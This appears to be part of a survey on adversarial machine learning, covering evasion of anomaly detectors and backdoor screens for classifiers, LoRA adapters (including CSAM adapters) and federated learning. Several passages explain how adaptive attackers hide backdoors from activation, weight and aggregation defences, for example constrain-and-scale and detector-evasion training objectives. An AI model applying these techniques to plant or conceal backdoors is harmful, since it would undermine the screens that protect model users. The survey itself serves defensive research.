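In the app store, the high threshold has probability (10 − 4)/8 = 3/4, as before. With these probabilities, the attacker's extra reward from a stronger attack equals the extra risk.

The attacker also chooses at random, mostly in proportion to how often harmless users produce the same features. This imitates normal activity, as the blending attacks on PAYL do, but only among the more rewarding attacks. In the app store, the maker would choose each version half the time.

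The result depends on the attacker keeping the reward after getting caught. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for malicious apps and fake news, which do some harm before anyone removes them, but not for spam, which earns nothing if the filter blocks it. They also assume that the penalty for getting caught is the same for every attack and that both sides know all the payoffs.

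### Where repeated retraining ends up

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reversed the order of moves. In their model, the attacker changes the harmful objects first, and the defender then retrains the classifier on the changed objects. The attacker expects this and chooses the change that will be most profitable after retraining. Only objects that pass bring any profit, and the profit from each one shrinks as the attacker changes it more:

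$$g = \max(k - a\,|x - x_0|,\; 0),$$

where $k$ is the profit from an unchanged object, $x_0$ and $x$ are the attribute's values before and after the change, and $a$ is the penalty per unit of change. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

For example, malware that sends spam from people's computers could avoid detection by sending almost nothing, but the spammer would then gain too little from it. The defender could lower the limit on outgoing mail to catch malware that sends little spam, but would then flag too many ordinary computers. Both sides stop adjusting somewhere in between, and the defender needs to know whether the detector is still good enough at that point.

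A detector's initial accuracy is a poor guide to this. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared three attributes a classifier might use, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless objects. The values of each attribute follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for harmless objects is always 1. An unchanged harmful object earns a profit of 1. The initial errors in the table follow from these distributions.

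| Average for harmful objects | Penalty per unit of change | Initial error | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The attribute with the lowest initial error has the highest error at equilibrium, because the attacker can change it without penalty. The attribute with the largest penalty hardly gets worse, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with. The attribute between these two is the best long-term choice.

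An attacker doesn't always have to make harmful objects look completely normal. In another of their examples, 80 percent of all mail is spam, and a suspicious feature occurs in 80 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate message is six times as bad as letting a spam message through. If spammers remove the feature until only 15 percent of spam has it, a message with the feature is still six times as likely to be spam as legitimate. Blocking it is then no longer worth the risk, so the best available rule is to let everything through.

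The defender can change the outcome by raising the penalty for faking an attribute. An online lender studied by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues never checked whether applicants owned their homes, so applicants could lie about it without penalty. In the simulations, penalties had little effect on the attacker's behaviour below a certain level, and raising them beyond a second, higher level made little further difference.

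### Dropping features that look redundant

Developers often remove features that add little accuracy, because a classifier with too many features can fit accidental patterns in its training data. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed that removing them can help an attacker. If a filter counts "money" but its developers have dropped "cash" as redundant, a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and lose hardly any of the message's meaning.

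Lowd and Meek's cost function misses this because it treats each feature separately. Deleting "money" counts as one change and adding "cash" as another, so the replacement costs 2 if each change costs 1. Li and Vorobeychik put features that can stand in for one another into groups. If $x^A$ is the attacker's ideal message and $F_i$ is the group that contains feature $i$, the cost of sending $x'$ instead is

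$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i,\; x'_j \ne x^A_j} a_i\,|x'_j - x^A_i|.$$

The formula compares each feature of the ideal message with the changed features in the same group and uses the closest match. The ideal message contains "money", and the new message contains "cash", which matches it exactly, so the replacement costs 0. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1.

Tests of this effect used spam from the Enron email collection, between 5 and 1,000 features, and four kinds of classifier. Without an attacker, each classifier's error stopped falling at some number of features. With an attacker, the best number of features was typically higher, and the error could be much higher too. Letting the attacker replace up to two letters in a word could make the increase larger.

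The obvious remedy is to merge each group into a single feature, so that "money" and "cash" count as the same word. On the Enron messages, merging often worked better than two existing game-based methods, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, the collection that Dalvi and colleagues had used. The defender also has to know the groups in advance, and spammers can invent new spellings.

Li and Vorobeychik also built a full Stackelberg model, in which the defender moves first. They treat each malicious training example as the ideal message of a different attacker. Each attacker looks for the version that gets through with the least departure from its ideal, but has a limited number of queries and a limit on the total departure. If it finds no version within these limits, it sends the ideal message. The defender chooses the feature weights that work best after all the attackers have responded.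 This method outperformed all the alternatives on each of their three datasets, and it used more features when the attackers had more queries.

In the main comparison, however, each attacker was limited to 5 or 10 queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's searches for good disguises had taken a median of more than 100,000. The evidence that the method outperforms other classifiers is therefore strongest for attackers who can make very few queries.

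Adding features to a screen is not always worthwhile. In a simulation with five attributes, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues got an equilibrium error of about 6 percent with all five and 11 percent with the best three, and they considered using those three an economical choice. Dropping a feature is most dangerous when the attacker can use it in place of one that the screen still checks.

### Hiding how Anagram divides a packet

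Suppose a screen uses rule $k$ with probability $\beta_k$, and $A_k$ is the set of objects that rule $k$ accepts. The probability that an object $x$ gets through is then

$$P(\text{accept } x) = \sum_k \beta_k \, \mathbf{1}[x \in A_k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If there are four equally likely rules and an attack satisfies only one of them, it gets through a quarter of the time. The attacker can no longer build one object around one known rule and be sure that it will pass.

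Anagram, the network detector that Wang and colleagues designed as a successor to PAYL, applies this idea to packets. It first records every short sequence of bytes that occurs in normal traffic, for example every sequence of five bytes. It doesn't count how often each one occurs. A packet's score is the share of its sequences that are not in the record:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T}.$$

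Anagram also keeps a second list of sequences from known attacks and gives them extra weight. In one test on real web traffic, it detected every attack using five-byte sequences and flagged about 0.006 percent of normal packets.

Wang and colleagues then padded a blending attack with long web addresses from the target site, which contain only normal sequences. The padding greatly reduced the scores, but at least 15 to 20 percent of each packet's sequences still came from the attack code, and Anagram detected every version. In the worst case, detection required a threshold that also flagged about 0.1 percent of normal packets.

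To make padding harder, the detector divides each packet into parts in a way the attacker doesn't know. Suppose a packet has 1,000 sequences, 100 of them new, and the threshold is 15 percent. The whole packet scores 10 percent and would pass. If the detector divides it into two halves and 80 of the new sequences fall into the same half, that half scores 16 percent and the detector flags the packet.

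Wang and colleagues tried two versions. In randomised modelling, the detector learns a separate description of normal traffic for each part of a packet. In tests with PAYL, this stopped the mimicry attack but required considerably more computation. In randomised testing, Anagram keeps a single record of normal sequences and divides only the packets it checks. It scores each part separately and uses the highest score. This adds little computation, and on average it flagged about as many normal packets as before, although the number varied more from one division to another.

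The division couldn't be completely random, because cutting a packet into tiny pieces destroys the sequences that Anagram looks for. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated a pattern, for example 100 bytes long, along the packet and required each run of bytes assigned to the same part to be at least 10 bytes long. They also kept the two parts similar in size. These restrictions leave fewer than 4.5 million ways to divide a packet. If each response from the detector ruled out half of them, an attacker would need only about 22 responses to find the right one.

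*Randomized anagram revisited* showed that an attacker can recover the secret pattern by sending chosen inputs to the detector for a short time. An attacker who knows the pattern can evade Anagram more easily than if it used no randomisation. One likely reason is that dividing a packet breaks up some of its sequences. With the shortest permitted runs, the cuts split 40 percent of all five-byte sequences, and an attacker who knows where the cuts are can place suspicious sequences there.

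### The secret key of KIDS

KIDS, short for Keyed IDS (intrusion detection system), borrows from cryptography, where certain operations are practically impossible without a secret key. In KIDS, both the learned model and the score depend on the key, so an attacker without it can't privately calculate the score of a planned attack.

*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who can send requests to KIDS and observe its responses can recover the key with only a small number of requests. A large number of possible keys does not by itself make such a system safe. If a key determines which of 40 features a screen uses, there are about a trillion possible keys, but an attacker who can find out about one feature at a time needs only 40 answers.

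A good cipher doesn't leak its key in this way, because a partly correct key gives no sign of being close. A detector can hardly avoid giving such signs, because it has to accept most normal traffic whatever the key is and give similar scores to similar packets. A small change in a packet can therefore reveal something about a small part of the key.

Secrets have also failed to protect newer systems. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 language-model defences, some of which relied on information that the attacker wasn't supposed to have, and adaptive attacks got past those as well.

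### When randomness helps

The app store draws a new threshold for every app, so learning an earlier threshold doesn't help the maker with the next app. Anagram's pattern and the key of KIDS stay the same from one packet to the next, which gives the attacker time to learn them. A defender can replace the secret regularly. This is much easier with Anagram's randomised testing, because its record of normal sequences doesn't depend on the pattern, than with KIDS, which would have to relearn its model for each new key.

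Even with a new draw every time, an attacker can keep trying. An attack that gets through a quarter of the time has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Randomness therefore works best if each failure costs the attacker something, such as an account, a reputation or a working exploit that the defender can now recognise. It also has to leave the attacker uncertain about the result, and it can't do that if some harmful object satisfies every rule:

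$$M \cap A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_K \ne \emptyset,$$

where $M$ is the set of objects that achieve the attacker's goal. Such an object gets through every time, whatever the probabilities are and however well the defender keeps the secret.

In the divided packet above, the attacker could spread the 100 new sequences evenly, so that every part scores about 10 percent under any division. Wang and colleagues considered an extreme version, in which each packet is normal except for a single instruction of the attack. To catch every such packet, Anagram would have to flag almost anything unfamiliar, which would mean flagging 10 to 25 percent of all packets.

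They argued that even this rate could be acceptable if Anagram didn't block the flagged packets but sent them to a slower second server that checks for attacks as it runs. If that server takes 20 percent longer and handles 10 percent of the traffic, the average delay increases by only 2 percent. The attacker would also have to send one packet for every instruction, which slows the attack and gives other detectors more to detect.

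## Screening models and adapters by their weights and activations

A backdoored model offers a screen less evidence than a spam message or a malicious PDF does, because its harmful behaviour stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. But training in a backdoor changes the model's weights, and triggered inputs produce unusual activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input). Researchers have looked for traces of backdoors in both the weights and the activations.

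### Poisoned examples as outliers

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry searched for poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to some pictures of ships and labels them as dogs. The classifier learns to label a picture as a dog if it looks like a dog or contains a yellow square. The altered ships and the real dogs have the same label, but their activations differ because the square has to override everything that makes the picture look like a ship.

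The method takes all training examples with the same label and collects their activations $h_i$ in one of the later layers. It then finds the direction $v$ in which these activations vary most and scores each example by its distance from the average $\bar h$ in that direction:

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

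This works if the trigger shifts the activations far enough. If the attacker has poisoned a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples and the trigger shifts them by a vector $\Delta$, the variance in that direction increases by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the activations of real dogs have a variance of 2 in one direction, perhaps because dogs differ in size, and 1 in every other direction. Suppose also that the attacker has poisoned 5 percent of the examples. If the trigger shifts them by 10 units in one of the other directions, the variance there rises from 1 to 5.75. The method picks that direction, and the poisoned examples score around 90, compared with around 1 for real dogs. If the trigger shifts them by only 3 units, the variance rises to 1.43, which is still less than 2, so the method picks the direction of dog size and the scores don't reflect the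 trigger.

The attacker can therefore evade detection as long as the trigger causes less variation than the clean examples already have, even if poisoned examples don't look the same as clean ones.

### Attacks that remove the separation

Spectral signatures and several related defences rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the activations. Tan and Shokri (2020), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, designed an attack against this assumption. Their attacker controls the whole training process, as someone who uploads a finished model to a hub does. The attacker trains a second network to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones by their activations, and trains the model to make that network fail:

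$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{det}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs, $L_{\text{det}}$ measures the second network's errors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight the attacker gives to stealth. The attack evaded detection by spectral signatures, and the backdoor kept a high success rate.

An attacker who only contributes training data can't add a term to the objective, but Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that poisoned data can be enough. Their attacker adds some triggered images with the target label, as usual, and others with their correct labels. With 100 of each, the trigger predicts the target label only half the time. The model therefore has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, which keeps the activations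 of poisoned examples closer to those of clean ones.

The correctly labelled images that help hide the backdoor also weaken it somewhat. To compensate, Qi and colleagues used a stronger trigger during the attack than in the training data. The attack success rate stayed high, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Both attacks targeted image classifiers and defences that examine activations. Attackers have since found ways to make backdoors less visible in the weights too, according to research that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite.

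### A 20-number signature for each adapter

A hub usually has neither the training data nor the trigger, so it can't compare the activations of clean and poisoned examples. In 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built an adapter screen that needs only the weights. It examines four matrices in an attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix passes the result on.

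An adapter stores each change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. The screen first reduces this product to a small square matrix with the same non-zero singular values. At rank 16, this matrix has only 16 rows and columns, so finding the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ takes little computation. The screen then calculates its five statistics, which in symbols are

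$$\sigma_1, \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F, \qquad E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \qquad K = \text{kurtosis of the entries},$$

where $\pi_j$ is each singular value's share of the total and $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$ is the overall size of the change. Here are four of them for two imaginary changes of rank 4:

| Singular values | Largest | Overall size | Share of the largest | Entropy |
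|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 5.1 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The second change acts mostly in one direction, which is the pattern that the researchers expected from a backdoor.

The screen standardises the 20 resulting numbers, the signature $\Phi$, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training set. The logistic regression then turns them into a score:

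$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde\Phi + b)}}.$$

For each model family, the researchers trained 400 harmless adapters on eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". They used 80 percent of these adapters to fit the regression and the rest to set the threshold. The screen correctly classified all 50 harmless and all 50 poisoned test adapters for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

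No single statistic was best for all three models. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone had an AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did better. The overall size of the change was the weakest statistic, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. In some Llama adapters, the researchers could read the backdoor's output from the weights. When they translated the strongest direction of the output matrix into tokens, variants of "hack" ranked about fifth on average at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, but were usually missing from the top 20 at 1 percent.

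### How far the result extends

The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the adapters used to fit the screen. The harmless ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The test therefore measures how well the screen detects new copies of familiar backdoors. These backdoors, in which a trigger produces a fixed word, are also about the simplest kind. The researchers assumed that the attacker wouldn't adapt to the screen.

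The screen uses only the attention matrices in one layer, so an attacker who adapted to it could try putting the backdoor in other matrices or layers. Lelle trained backdoored adapters that changed both the attention matrices and the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Replacing the activations of one MLP matrix in the middle and later layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 percent, but replacing those of the attention value matrix made no meaningful difference. If an adapter's backdoor is mostly in the MLP blocks, a screen of the attention matrices may have little to detect.

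The trace also depends on the base model. Lelle's best weight statistic measures how unevenly an adapter spreads its changes over the model's matrices. Its AUC was 1.00 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 for one with 7 billion. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58 percent in the larger model and zero in the smaller one. For a small Llama model, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but several other statistics separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly.

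The Llama comparison tried several statistics on only six adapters, so a perfect result could easily be luck. A defender would have to train a fair number of clean and poisoned adapters for a new model to find out which statistic works on it.

### Image adapters and the traces of training

Weight-based screening is especially useful when running an adapter would be illegal. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) looked for image adapters trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, so a hub can't check an adapter by looking at its output. These adapters don't need a hidden trigger, because their intended use is itself harmful.

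The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, gives the adapted model random noise and records its activations during the steps that would normally turn noise into a picture. It never produces the picture. If $\bar H(\Delta; \nu_j)$ is the average activation for noise sample $\nu_j$ with adapter $\Delta$, the adapter's features are

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar H(\Delta; \nu_j).$$

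The researchers compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used compressed weights, first testing both on adapters for ordinary images and adapters for legal adult content. In a controlled experiment with 1,000 adapters of each type, the weight classifier often did better on datasets it hadn't seen. But for two of the three image models, it could also distinguish adapters trained on different datasets of the same type, such as two collections of ordinary photographs. Gaussian probing was close to guessing on that task but still separated ordinary from adult content, which suggests that it relied more on the content itself.

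The difference mattered for around a thousand real adapters from CivitAI, a hub for image models. Makers of adult adapters tended to use a higher rank (median 64, compared with 32), a higher learning rate and slightly more training steps, all of which tend to produce larger weight changes. A classifier given only the norm (size) of each layer's weight change did about as well as the one given the compressed weights.

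The classifier learned to use the norms because they separated its training examples well enough. But the norms reflect how people trained the adapters, so an attacker can change them without retraining on different content. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled every layer of the test adapters to the same norm, the weight classifier's AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. PDF classifiers had similarly learned to associate malware with a lack of fonts. Rescaling a layer also changes how strongly the adapter acts there, so a complete test would measure how well the rescaled adapters still work.

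For the final test, authorised organisations provided access to adapters specialised in CSAM, 18 for one image model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. Gaussian probing identified all of them. It wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary adapters for the first two models and 4.2 percent for the third. However, finding 18 out of 18 is still compatible with missing about 15 percent of such adapters in the long run.

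### Using the direction of a change instead of its size

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried a measure that ignores size altogether. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), they start from a simple model of what an adapter learns:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{\top}.$$

The vector $a$ represents the cue that activates the adapter, $w$ is what the adapter adds to the model's computation, and $\gamma$ is the strength. The leading left singular vector of $\Delta W$, $u_1$, points along $w$. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles the norm of $\Delta W$ but leaves $u_1$ unchanged. Choosing a different trigger word changes $a$, but $w$ must stay roughly the same for the adapter to produce the same content.

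The researchers used the apparent age of people in harmless pictures as a stand-in for illegal material, which they neither trained nor tested on. $u_1$ distinguished adapters trained on pictures of children, youths and adults with an AUC of 0.993. On 957 adapters covering seven subjects, its AUC was 0.976, compared with 0.850 for the norms. It did not predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser, so it seems to reflect what the adapter learned and not how someone trained it. A detector trained to tell ages apart did not confidently assign an age to any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

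In another test, some adapters produced people of a particular age only after a trigger. The average AUC fell to 0.83 but was still 0.96 for children, the group that matters most here.

Rescaling and lower numerical precision made almost no difference, and even random noise as large as the weights themselves reduced the AUC only to 0.985. But random noise is a weak test, because it doesn't push $u_1$ in any particular direction. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective evasion techniques, and withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Their published robustness results therefore cover only accidental or untargeted changes. The screen performs worse against a deliberate attack, but the results don't show how much worse.

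### Two defences tested against an attacker who knows about them

Two other papers from 2026 report results for adaptive attackers. Both defences depend on the geometry of an adapter's changes, though neither paper is about a pure accept-or-reject screen.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, present SCOPE, a method for finding out what an image adapter was made to produce if its creator hasn't said. The concept might be a real person's face or an artist's style. An adapter responds to an input $z$ with a strength of

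$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 (v_j \cdot z)^2,$$

where the $v_j$ are its input directions. If one direction has a singular value of 10 and another has a value of 1, an input along the first produces a response a hundred times as strong by this measure. SCOPE searches for words and phrases that line up with the two strongest directions, generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, and picks the prompt whose pictures are consistent with each other and differ most from those of the base model. Using the strongest directions was essential. The average distance from the hidden concept was 0.114 with them and 0.334 with random directions, on a scale where 0.3 or less counts as a match.

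Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to suppress backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests. They calculate the model's refusal direction with and without the adapter. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In their example, the cosine similarity between the two directions was lower for five backdoored adapters than for a clean one. LoRA-Patch then adds steering vectors in the last eight layers to push activations back towards the base model's refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the average attack success rate from 77 to 39 percent, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 72 to 70 percent.

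In both papers, the adaptive attacker adds a term to the training objective:

| | SCOPE | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | That the method uses the strongest input directions, but not how many or in which layers | Which directions the defence compares; the attack also covers the same eight layers |
| What the attacker tries to do | Spread the change more evenly over many directions | Keep the refusal directions close to those of the base model |
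| What has to survive | The creator's own prompt must still produce the concept | The backdoor and accuracy on maths problems |
| Result | 86.2% of adapters still worked, and 4.0% of those evaded SCOPE | The average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22% |

Adapting the attack to evade LoRA-Patch did not reduce its success rate or the model's accuracy before the defence was applied. The ordinary and adaptive attacks both succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, and accuracy was slightly higher with the adaptive ones. With the defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary ones. Huo and colleagues tried only one strength for the added term, so a better-tuned attack might succeed more often.

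SCOPE withstood the attack much better, although the attack changed the weights as intended. A measure of how strongly the weight changes concentrate in a few directions fell by 90 percent. This matters for the screen of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who expected that spreading a backdoor more evenly would make it less effective. In the SCOPE experiment, about one adapter in seven stopped producing its concept, and the rest still worked. Those were image adapters without backdoors, so the loss of effectiveness could be different for a language model, but it may well be small.

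SCOPE probably survived because it doesn't rely on concentration alone. It uses the weights only to find a few good prompts, then checks the resulting pictures for the concept. The adapter is useful to its creator only if those pictures show the concept, so the concept is like the conserved features of PDF malware. LoRA-Patch lacks this advantage because it measures refusal directions on requests without the trigger. The attacker can restore normal behaviour on those requests without changing the response to the trigger.

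The SCOPE attacker was also weaker, knowing only the general idea of the method. The adaptive attack raised the average distance from the concept from 0.112 to 0.162, and Qiu and colleagues tested it only with readable triggers, such as a person's name. The distance rose more, from 0.129 to 0.252, when creators made the much simpler change of replacing a readable trigger with a meaningless string. SCOPE's second stage also has to generate pictures, so a hub couldn't use it to look for the illegal adapters that Gaussian probing and $u_1$ are meant to find.

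## Limits on the size and direction of updates in federated learning

A hub can reject a suspicious adapter without affecting users of other adapters, but in federated learning a server combines updates from many participants into one shared model, so a malicious update that gets through affects everybody. The server can limit how far each participant moves the model, or give less weight to updates that point in suspicious directions.

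### How one update can dominate the average

A phone maker might use federated learning to improve keyboard suggestions without collecting what people type. In each round, the server sends the current model $G_t$ to $n$ participants. They train it on their own data and send back the change in its weights, $\Delta_k$. If everyone has equal weight, the new model is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k.$$

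This formula doesn't limit the size of an update. Suppose nine of ten participants send changes to some weight that add up to roughly zero. The tenth can then increase that weight by about 0.5 by sending a change of 5.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that replaces the whole shared model. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits the update $n(X - G_t)$, where $G_t$ is the current shared model and $n$ is the number of updates being averaged. After averaging, the shared model is approximately $X$. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates mostly cancel out.

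"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" reports tests of the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor with about 83,000, each a Reddit user. In both cases, one malicious update in a single round raised the backdoor accuracy (the paper's term for attack success rate) to almost 100 percent without making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Training on poisoned data without scaling up the update failed to insert a backdoor in one round. The successful backdoors faded at very different rates as honest participants continued to train the model.

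### Norm clipping and the bound it implies

The simplest defence is norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}.$$

If $M = 5$, the server divides an update of length 50 by ten and leaves one of length 3 unchanged. It could instead reject long updates, as a screen would. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that choosing between scaling and rejecting makes no difference against an attacker who knows $M$, since that attacker will always keep updates within the limit.

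After clipping, no update is longer than $M$, and averaging divides each one by $n$. One attacker therefore contributes at most $M/n$ per round, and the contributions over $T$ rounds can't add up to more than $TM/n$:

$$\left\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n}\,\text{clip}(\Delta_a^{t}) \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{TM}{n},$$

where $\Delta_a^t$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. With 100 participants and $M = 5$, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.05 per round and 2.5 over 50 rounds.

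The attacker can reach this maximum only by pushing in the same direction every time. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 100 random pushes move the model only about 10 times as far as one push. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for coordinating malicious updates within each round but not from one round to the next.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of participants the attacker controls in a round. But servers usually select only some participants each round. If the server picks $n$ of $N$ at random, one malicious participant takes part in about $Tn/N$ rounds, which reduces the expected maximum to $TM/N$. Some servers give more weight to participants with more data, and the bound then depends on how much data the attacker claims to have.

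The bound covers only what the attacker adds directly. Honest participants start the next round from the altered model, and their training may undo the change or reinforce it. Researchers also have to measure how much harm a change of a given length can do, because they can't infer it from the bound.

### How low the cap has to be

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server selected 30 participants per round, one of them always malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, and knew the cap $M$ on the size of an update. The attacker kept the backdoored model within $M/30$ of the current one, so that the update would stay within the cap after being multiplied by 30.

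The researchers tried caps of 3, 5 and 10, which limit the attacker's contribution to 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. The cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2, so this cap left nearly all of them unchanged. The cap of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model helped.

A cap of 3 was low enough for the attack Sun and colleagues tested, but it may not be for others. They thought better attacks might exist under the same cap, such as ones that plan several rounds ahead.

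Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a less encouraging result with their word predictor, using 1,000 participants per round, 50 of them malicious. A cap of 15 on update size prevented the attack from working for five of their ten backdoor sentences, but it still worked well for some of the others. Caps low enough to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate on ordinary text.

Some backdoors need a much longer update than others. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced this to 26.7, while changing the target to "palatable" increased it to 89.5. An attacker who doesn't care about the exact wording can choose a backdoor whose update is shorter than the cap, much as the attacker in Wagner and Soto's test switched to a goal that the intrusion detector pH allowed.

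Keeping the size limit $M$ secret gives little protection, because an attacker can estimate it by training a few honest models and measuring the lengths of their updates. The server has to set $M$ near the top of that range to avoid shrinking most honest updates.

### Cosine rules for updates

Norm clipping ignores direction, so some defences also use cosine similarity. They differ in what they compare each update with.

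FoolsGold compares participants' updates and gives less weight to those that are unusually similar. Updates will be unusually similar if one attacker controls several participants who all push the model the same way. Honest updates were almost perpendicular to each other in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, so a group of similar ones would stand out.

An attacker can evade a check for similar updates by splitting the change into perpendicular parts, one for each participant they control. If the server also clips each update to length $M$, splitting weakens the attack. Four identical updates of that length add up to $4M$, but four perpendicular ones add up to only $2M$. With $z$ malicious participants out of $n$, the most the attacker can shift the average falls from $zM/n$ to $\sqrt{z}\,M/n$. An attacker with only one participant loses no strength, because there is no second malicious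 update to compare.

FLTrust instead compares each update with a trusted reference update $g$ that the server provides. A simple rule of this kind gives each update the weight

$$w_k = \max(0,\; \cos(\Delta_k, g)).$$

This is the reverse of a similarity cap, since an update has to resemble a known-good direction instead of avoiding a known-bad one. It can work against a single attacker, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how much resemblance the server can require. If the server requires a cosine of at least $c$ with the reference direction, an attacker's update of length $M$ can still have a perpendicular component of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,M$. A minimum of 0.8 leaves $0.6M$ for the attack, and a minimum of 0.1 leaves more than $0.99M$. The server can set a high minimum only if honest updates also resemble the reference closely.

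AFA, one of the rules that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), compares each update with a weighted average of all the updates. It discards updates whose cosine similarity to this average is outside the usual range. The server needs no trusted data for this comparison, but malicious participants' updates also affect the average.

All these rules require the server to see individual updates, which can reveal something about participants' private data. Many designs therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. Participants could prove that their updates are within a norm cap without revealing them, but Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

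### Adding the screen to the attacker's objective

The server can also compare each submitted model with the previous shared model. If the shared model has length 10 and an honest participant adds a perpendicular update of length 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new models is 0.995. An attacker who scales up a similar update to length 10 lowers the similarity to 0.71, which is easy to detect.

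Bagdasaryan and colleagues' answer was constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains the backdoored model $X$ to minimise a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L(X) = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}}(X) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}(X), \qquad L_{\text{ano}}(X) = 1 - \cos(X, G_t).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor inputs, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ is the anomaly penalty. To evade a different screen, the attacker puts that screen's measure, such as the distance from $G_t$, into $L_{\text{ano}}$. After training, the attacker scales up the update as before.

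A lower $\alpha$ gives more weight to stealth. Suppose model A has a task loss of 0.2 and an anomaly penalty of 0.5, while model B has a task loss of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the weighted totals are 0.26 for A and 0.34 for B, so the attacker prefers A. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the totals are 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B, so the attacker prefers the stealthier model B.

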